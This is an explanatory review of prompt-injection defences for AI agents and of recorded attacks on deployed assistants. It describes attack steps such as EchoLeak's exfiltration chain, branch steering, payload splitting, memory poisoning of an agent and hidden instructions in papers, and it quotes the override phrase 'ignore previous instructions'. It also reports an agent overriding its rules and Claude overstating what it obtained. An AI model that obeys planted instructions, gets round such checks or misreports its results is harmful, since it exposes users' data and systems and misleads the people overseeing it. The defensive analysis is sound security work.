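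Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that takes the call, its inputs and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for `send_email` could require every recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment. If a planted sentence has made the quarantined model return the attacker's address, the policy refuses the call or asks the user. In the plain two-model pattern, the controller would have sent the invoice to the attacker.

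### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's first guarantee is that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. If the privileged model wrote a program with branches, the text may still affect which branch runs. The second guarantee is that a call doesn't run if it breaks a policy, as long as the labels are right.

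Neither guarantee ensures that a value's contents are true. Planted text can still corrupt a summary the user asks for, and if the invoice has two permitted readers, it can cause the agent to send the invoice to the wrong one. CaMeL also treats everything in the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't protect a user who pastes in a stranger's text.

The labels can also be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL relabels a variable when a program changes it, but not when a secret causes the program to skip the change. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its original public label, and an email sent only when the variable is "rich" reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't write the program, so this leak can occur only if the privileged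 model writes one with that structure. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and used Lean to prove its tracking rules sound. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

### Guarantees that fail between agents

A system can be insecure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system with a coordinating agent, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends messages. The user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, but an entry in the database contained an instruction to email the details to an outside address. The coordinator never acted on that instruction, but it copied the text into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that sent the email.

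The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents one field for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Averaged over five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

These were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence, so the zeros are weak evidence on their own. CaMeL's advantage over a filter is that its first guarantee doesn't depend on how an attacker words the text.

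### How much work gets done

The privileged model has to plan without reading any tool output, which makes some tasks harder. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by reading it, but a CaMeL program must handle the output before any model has read it, so developers first have to document every tool's output format.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, where a coordinator delegates professional work to four other agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL added less than one point to that drop. Stronger models seem better at writing plans in advance.

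They ran these tests without any policies, which can further reduce the number of tasks completed. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completes. Their own system, with its checks on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, so strict checking doesn't have to reduce task completion that much, at least in banking.

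CaMeL also has to run a second model. Willison notes that it can be small and cheap, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program. It could run on the user's computer, and then the company that provides the privileged model would never receive the user's mail.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place the two-model pattern and CaMeL among six designs. All six prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks, but they rule out different things.

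| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Any request the developer didn't foresee | Very little through outside text |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Changing the plan because of what it reads | Change the inputs to those calls, such as the body of an email |
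| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into one small question per document | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
| Two models | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by name | Decisions based on what the text says | Corrupt the text or values that the other model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL | Steps that nobody could plan in advance | The same, within the limits of any policies |
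| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Replies that take account of how the user put the question | Influence the search or action chosen before the removal |

A fixed plan gives little protection if the tools it allows are too general. For example, an agent that commits to using only a search command and a command for moving files can still move confidential files to a public folder.

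Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a mail and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness by planning in advance, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. It can plan for "tell my regular collaborators I'm away next week", if the plan allows for a list of recipients that the assistant has yet to look up. But it can't plan ahead for "deal with this morning's mail", because the messages determine what needs doing.

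A developer can also limit an agent's tools through the operating system. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes running AgentDojo's agent under seL4, an operating-system kernel that decides which functions the agent may call. Fewer attacks succeeded when the kernel restricted the functions. The model received the same list of functions either way, so the drop came from the kernel's restrictions. This helps when a task doesn't need the dangerous function. But an agent that has to make a payment needs permission to pay, and that permission doesn't by itself limit who gets the money. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

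### Letting through numbers and choices

Some tasks require the privileged model to learn something from untrusted text. An agent that fixes software bugs, for example, has to know what the bug report is about. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values or choices from a list that the developer wrote. None of these can hold a sentence such as "forward the invoice". The design also limits the length of lists so that an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers.

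In their scheduling agent, for example, the quarantined model reads the other person's emails and turns them into a list of time slots. The privileged model compares these with the user's calendar, and a third model writes the reply without reading the emails. A request for the whole calendar therefore never reaches a model that has the calendar. The other person could still learn when the user is free by proposing one slot after another, as they could with a human secretary.

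| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary design | Tasks completed, restricted design | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary design | Attacks that succeeded, restricted design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did no harm when a few numbers or time slots contained what the agent needed. It did much more harm with bug reports, because the design reduces each one to a category, an estimate of difficulty and a list of file and line numbers. The bug-fixing design is also expensive to run. The ordinary design uses a single agent, while this one uses one agent to study the report, another to explore the code three times and write three plans, a judge to pick a plan and a final agent to make the repair.

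Restricted answers can still be false. The shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review and takes the median of each across all reviews, so one dishonest review has little effect. If five reviews score 9, 8, 8, 7 and 0 for support, the median is 8. An attacker who writes most of the reviews can still control the result, just as they could mislead human shoppers.

### Agents that operate a screen

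Planning in advance is much harder for an agent that looks at a screen and clicks, because it can't know what the screen will show. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers the questions written into the plan. The plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

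On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It was also vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most plans include a step that closes any cookie notice, so an attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one. The agent clicks it and is taken to the attacker's site while still following its plan.

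CaMeL's policies are of little use here, because a policy can check the recipient of an email, but the coordinates of a click don't show what the click will do. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second model as a check, and they devised attacks aimed at the weaknesses of each method.

### Asking the user

When software can't determine whether an action is safe, it can ask the user. Meta's rule relies on user approval for agents with all three properties, and CaMeL asks for it when a recipient is unknown. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" on every such request.

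Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. But Anthropic also commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers doing coding work, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing the prompts. Still, fatigue would produce this kind of decline.

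The replacement, called auto mode, is a classifier that reviews each action. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but as a filter it provides no guarantee. In an outside evaluation, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks had been developed against an older model, and newer Claude models without auto mode failed only 0.09% of the time, so the test could show very little about what auto mode adds.

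Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but doubts that it can stop every attack. For example, a software package's instructions might tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, using a command that looks routine but steals data. He would rather run agents without access to anything worth stealing.

Approval may work better when the software asks for it rarely and shows people something they will read. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual commands. They seem to read the plans, though they may reject them because they disagree with the approach, not because they suspect an attack. A design that plans in advance could show the user its plan before any model reads untrusted text. Checking a finished email is less reliable because a hijacked assistant can hide data in invisible characters, as Beurer-Kellner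 and colleagues note.

### The systems-security case and its cost

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general argument for these designs. An operating system doesn't trust the programs it runs. It checks their requests against a policy and should stay secure even if a program is hostile. The paper proposes treating the model the same way, with a small, predictable program that checks every action. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. The adaptive attacks described earlier support this conjecture but don't prove it.

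The paper examines 11 attacks on real products and finds that all of them involved information flowing somewhere it shouldn't. In one, Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which looks up an address on the network. An attacker could put stolen data in the address. A check protects a system only if it covers every route, which is hard when an agent can use a whole computer.

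The main objection to these designs is that they make agents less useful. Agents often need to follow instructions they find, such as the documentation for a tool they haven't used before, and a strict design forbids this. Labels also accumulate, because when a model reads several sources together, the software can't tell which of them affected the output and must give the output all of their labels. After a few steps, nearly everything is labeled both secret and untrusted, and the policies block ordinary work.

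Someone also has to write the policies, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that its checking software needed separate settings for each of AgentDojo's four environments. A mailbox or bank account allows a limited set of actions, but an agent that can do anything on a computer has no such limit, and a rule like "don't share sensitive data" is too vague for a program to check. A language model could translate such rules into code, but security would then depend on a model's judgement again. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that developers can secure agents built for one application but cannot yet secure general-purpose agents.

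Developers can make exceptions to strict rules, for example by letting an agent follow documentation digitally signed by its publisher. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a signature shows where a document came from, but not that its instructions are safe to follow.

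## What has been seen in deployed systems

How much usefulness a developer should give up for security depends partly on how often people attack real systems and what happens when they do. The evidence comes from collections of jailbreak prompts, searches of the web, security companies' records and a few incidents. Most of it is about attempts, and far less shows whether they worked.

### Jailbreak prompts in circulation

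For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites, and 1,405 of them (about 9%) were jailbreaks.

Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and one Discord user shared 36 over 250 days.

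Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts and circulated for an average of 42 days. The larger families lasted 208 days on average. People shared the original "Do Anything Now" prompt and its close variants from January to October 2023, then stopped, perhaps because OpenAI had trained its models to resist them.

These figures measure how long people kept posting a prompt, which may be longer or shorter than the time it worked. When Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the main families on the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, about 71% of them succeeded less than a tenth of the time. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. This fits the earlier explanation that a developer can block a famous text more easily than a new one.

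Public collections also miss prompts when they are new. Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked each other not to post it where OpenAI might find it.

This evidence is old, and about 90% of the jailbreaks on the largest website in the collection targeted GPT-3.5. By July 2026, according to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, AI companies were patching single-prompt jailbreaks and banning abusive accounts almost immediately. Attackers had started splitting their requests, for example by asking for a general explanation of a technique and then for the code. They also looked for the mainstream model with the weakest rules.

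Some attackers now put the jailbreak in a file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of every session, so they don't have to repeat it. Criminal forums sell such files ready-made, and the buyer can become a victim too. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a jailbreak bundle for OpenAI's Codex that also rewrites the agent's trusted instructions to make the agent advertise another company's AI service.

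### Planted instructions on the public web

The most detailed count of indirect injections comes from Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Fewer than half of the matches were real injections, and many of the others came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After checking the matches, they were left with 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

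Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387. The table shows what these instructions were for. One instruction can have several purposes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Purpose | Instructions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt the model's output, for example by demanding random numbers | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
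| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | Under 0.1% |

Khodayari and Acharya classify disruption as offensive, which makes the web look more hostile than it probably is. Of 2,042 hosts, they found disruptive instructions on 1,864 and instructions protecting content on 1,795, so at least 1,617 had both. Many of the disruptive instructions probably come from site owners who want to keep automated collectors away. The plainly dangerous instructions, about 1% of the total, are the 13 that sought data and another 157 that contained commands, such as one to delete a database.

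Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the instructions. In the web archive, site operators had planted about 81% of the instructions, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts. About 70% of the instructions in the full collection were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

Of the pages that had an instruction in October 2025 and an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an instruction in the archived copy. This figure leaves out instructions that were removed before October 2025. But by January 2026, about a third of the instructions in the pages' main HTML elements had disappeared.

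Models that are only summarising a page rarely follow these hidden instructions. Khodayari and Acharya tested 100 of them on 13 models, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed models. It was highest for pages in plain text, at 3.9%, perhaps because that format removes the markup that shows an instruction was hidden. None of the models had tools, so the test didn't measure how often an agent would act on such instructions.

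### What three companies reported

Google's security team searched several versions of the same web archive and published its findings in April 2026. It looked for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each one was out of place, and had people check the results. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, guidance on how to summarise the page, or attempts to win recommendations for a business or keep AI agents out. One sent AI readers to a page that never stops loading.

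Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and described them as less sophisticated than attacks researchers had already published. It also found commands to delete a user's files, which it thought unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so outsiders cannot tell what share was malicious or how many pages the growth represents.

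Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a more alarming account in March 2026. In its detection data, 28.6% of planted instructions were meant to make a model produce irrelevant output. Another 14.2% were meant to destroy data, 9.5% to get past automated moderation, 8.1% to promote malicious sites in search results and 6.2% to trigger payments. Unit 42 rates the last four aims, which add up to 38%, as high or critical in severity.

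The gap between 38% and 1% has at least two causes. Unit 42's data come from what its detectors encountered, and the company gives no totals. It also rates an instruction by the harm it would do if a model with the right permissions followed it. It therefore rates a hidden comment with an instruction to delete the model's database as critical, though Google attributed similar text to people running experiments or playing pranks.

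Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the methods it found on the web for getting past a model's safeguards as social engineering, including claims of authority, fake "developer modes" and "Do Anything Now" personas. Payload splitting, which here means spreading one command over several page elements, made up 1.8%.

Check Point Research's July 2026 report covers prompts scanned by the company's detectors. Detections of short malicious texts stayed about level, while detections of long ones rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the traffic it observed. Because long texts often contain web pages or documents, the company takes the rise as a sign that indirect injection is becoming a practical threat.

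That inference is weakened because the report doesn't give a false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean text would produce the same rate even with no attackers. Check Point also notes that prompts were getting longer as agents read more outside material, which could have changed the number of false alarms as well as the number of attacks.

All three companies sell related products. Google sells Gemini and products built on it. Palo Alto Networks sells web filters, a secure browser and protection for AI systems, and Unit 42 names these products in its report. Check Point sells software that monitors the prompts employees send to AI services, along with other defences. The two security companies therefore have a reason to emphasise danger, and Google has a reason to emphasise that its models are prepared, though this doesn't make their data wrong.

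### Tools that criminals offer for sale

Other security companies have published individual finds. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from April 2026, describes ten instructions planted on live sites, whose aims include fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that in July the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

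Later that month Proofpoint, which sells email security, reported that criminals were developing injection tools and advertising them on closed forums. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). August coverage, such as Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), drew on the same research, so it is not independent evidence.

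An advertisement shows only that a seller expects buyers, so the advertised tool may not work. Check Point Research, for example, describes a market for chatbots built for crime, such as WormGPT, that grew and then shrank as users found the products technically weak. Most serious attackers went back to mainstream models.

The trade in stolen accounts is better documented. One campaign took login details for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI providers from more than 30,000 files that developers had left exposed online. Buyers save money, and their activity appears to come from the real account holder. An attacker could also send the parts of a split request from stolen accounts.

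### Demonstrations against real products

Many of the best-known cases are demonstrations, in which researchers attack a product and report the flaw to its maker. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail and files to answer questions. It worked in four steps:

1. The attacker sends an email with instructions worded as if for a human reader, so Microsoft's injection detector doesn't flag it.
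2. The user later asks Copilot about something at work, and its retrieval program selects the email along with confidential material.
3. The planted text gets Copilot to put some of that material in the address of an image. Copilot was meant to remove outside links, but it missed one way of writing them.
4. The user's browser loads the image automatically. It accepts only approved addresses, but one of these belongs to a Microsoft service that passes the request on to the attacker's server.

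EchoLeak does not require the user to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Software could have stopped either of the last two steps even if the model had been completely fooled, which is a good reason to use designs that restrict outgoing data.

Coding agents are vulnerable in a similar way because they trust project files. Check Point Research found that a setting in a project file could make Claude Code run an attacker's command as soon as it opened the project, before the developer had seen the file. Another flaw let an attacker route the developer's session through a server that captured access keys. An attacker could deliver the file in a proposed code change or a malicious repository. Anthropic has patched both flaws.

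In both cases the application carried out the setting itself, so an attacker didn't need to persuade the model, and better training against injection would have made no difference. Real attackers later targeted the same kind of tool. In May 2026, somebody published the code of a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud. A copycat campaign then hit more than 5,500 code repositories in an afternoon and planted persistent malware inside Claude Code and other coding tools.

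In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security* that all four exploit the same underlying flaw, but the attack from Manifold Security is a reason to be careful about grouping them. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension waits for the user to click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, such as reading Gmail. It did not check that the click was real, so any other extension in the browser could forge one with six lines of code. If the user had switched on a mode that lets Claude act without asking, Claude read the email silently.

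This attack does not use text to deceive the model, and the remedy is an ordinary check that a person made the click. Like prompt injection, though, it is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker gets a program with broad permissions to misuse them.

Check Point Research demonstrated an attack on OpenClaw, an agent that can keep a long-term memory, through a series of ordinary Discord messages. A user with no special privileges got the agent to store notes that made it trust that user more. Eventually the agent ranked the user's requests above its own rules and ran a fake "system update", a command it had earlier refused, which gave the attacker control of the computer. Check Point distinguishes this from prompt injection because the attack gradually rewrote the memory, but it is also a form of multi-turn escalation in which the steps persist between conversations.

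### Real attempts with no confirmed victim

People outside research have also tried to manipulate deployed systems, though it is often unclear whether they succeeded. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an automated advertising reviewer approve it. The attacker used invisible text, encoding, several languages and commands split between page elements, and labelled the methods in the code.

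A scammer built this attack for use, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a deployed advertising reviewer. Even if someone lost money to the scam, that wouldn't show the attack had fooled a reviewer, since the page could have reached its victims by other means.

DQ Channels' *Malware speaks to AI* describes a malicious program that contained a message to any AI system analysing it, but the injection failed.

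Researchers have also hidden instructions for AI reviewers in their papers. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported such instructions in 17 preprints by researchers from 14 institutions in eight countries. Some were instructions to give only a positive review, written in white or tiny text that a person wouldn't notice but a model would read. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who hand their work to a chatbot. That explanation would fit better if the instruction had been to include an odd word, which would expose a chatbot's review, rather than to praise the paper.

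Nobody established that the hidden text had changed a decision. Some authors said they would withdraw their papers, and the International Conference on Machine Learning declared it misconduct to hide such instructions to obtain a favourable review. A journal or conference can also remove invisible text before a model reads a paper, though that wouldn't remove visible instructions.

Some businesses have planted instructions in the memory of AI assistants. Check Point Research cites a Microsoft report of 50 cases from 31 companies that put "Summarize with AI" links on their websites. Clicking a link instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were legitimate and weren't trying to break into anything, but the stored instruction could skew recommendations long after the user had closed the page. The harm would be hard to detect, because a biased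 recommendation looks the same as an unbiased one.

### An espionage campaign that combined two methods

The best-known case of actual harm involved a jailbreak. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it disclosed in November and attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

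According to Anthropic, the attackers combined role-play with payload splitting. They told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was testing a client's defences. They divided the operation into small technical tasks that a real tester might request, such as scanning a system or checking a login. Either method might have been less effective alone, but Anthropic published no test of that.

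Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Over about ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Outside experts questioned the report. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, criticised it for not including indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for. He also argued that the attackers had done nothing new, since they relied on existing open-source tools. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more cooperation from a model than ordinary users do. Others pointed out that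 Anthropic benefits from describing its product as powerful.

These objections mostly concern how autonomous and how novel the campaign was. The 80–90% figure depends on how one counts work, and outsiders can't check it without the logs. The account of the jailbreak is more plausible because it requires no unusual ability and agrees with the laboratory results on splitting tasks across requests, though it still relies on one company's records.

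Check Point Research describes an intrusion in which a criminal breached several Mexican government agencies. The attacker pasted hacking instructions once into the file that Claude Code reads at the start of each session, and later sessions followed them without a new jailbreak. The file was a jailbreak because the attacker controlled the agent, but the same kind of file would be an indirect injection if a user's agent read it in a stranger's repository.

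### Why the record is misleading

Successful attacks are easy to miss. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen only an ordinary answer, and a hijacked mail assistant can forward an invoice and leave that out of its summary. In most of the AI-assisted intrusions that Check Point Research documented, the attackers' own mistakes or monitoring by the AI provider, rather than the victims' defences, revealed the AI's role. A small number of known victims is therefore weak evidence that few people have been harmed.

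The web counts have a different problem, because they depend on which phrases were searched for. Khodayari and Acharya report that 99% of the planted instructions openly try to replace the model's task, but their search terms included "ignore previous instructions" and its variants. In the *BrowseSafe++* collection, injections of that kind made up only 11%. A phrase search would miss an instruction disguised as office procedure.

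These searches also miss private email, most social media and pages behind a login, where an agent is most likely to have valuable permissions. A site can show planted text only to AI agents and serve a clean page to the archive's crawler.

Other biases make the danger look larger. A prank copied across a thousand pages of one website can count for more than a careful attack on a single page. Security companies tend to publish what their products detect, and their reports repeat one another's findings. Check Point Research, for example, cites both Khodayari and Acharya's count and Forcepoint's ten cases in support of its own findings, so adding up the reports would count some instructions twice.

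Researchers usually give a company time to repair a product before they publish, so fixed flaws are over-represented among the published demonstrations. This makes the demonstrations a poor guide to how many flaws remain unfixed. A flaw that a company can't repair, or that a criminal found first and kept secret, may never be published.
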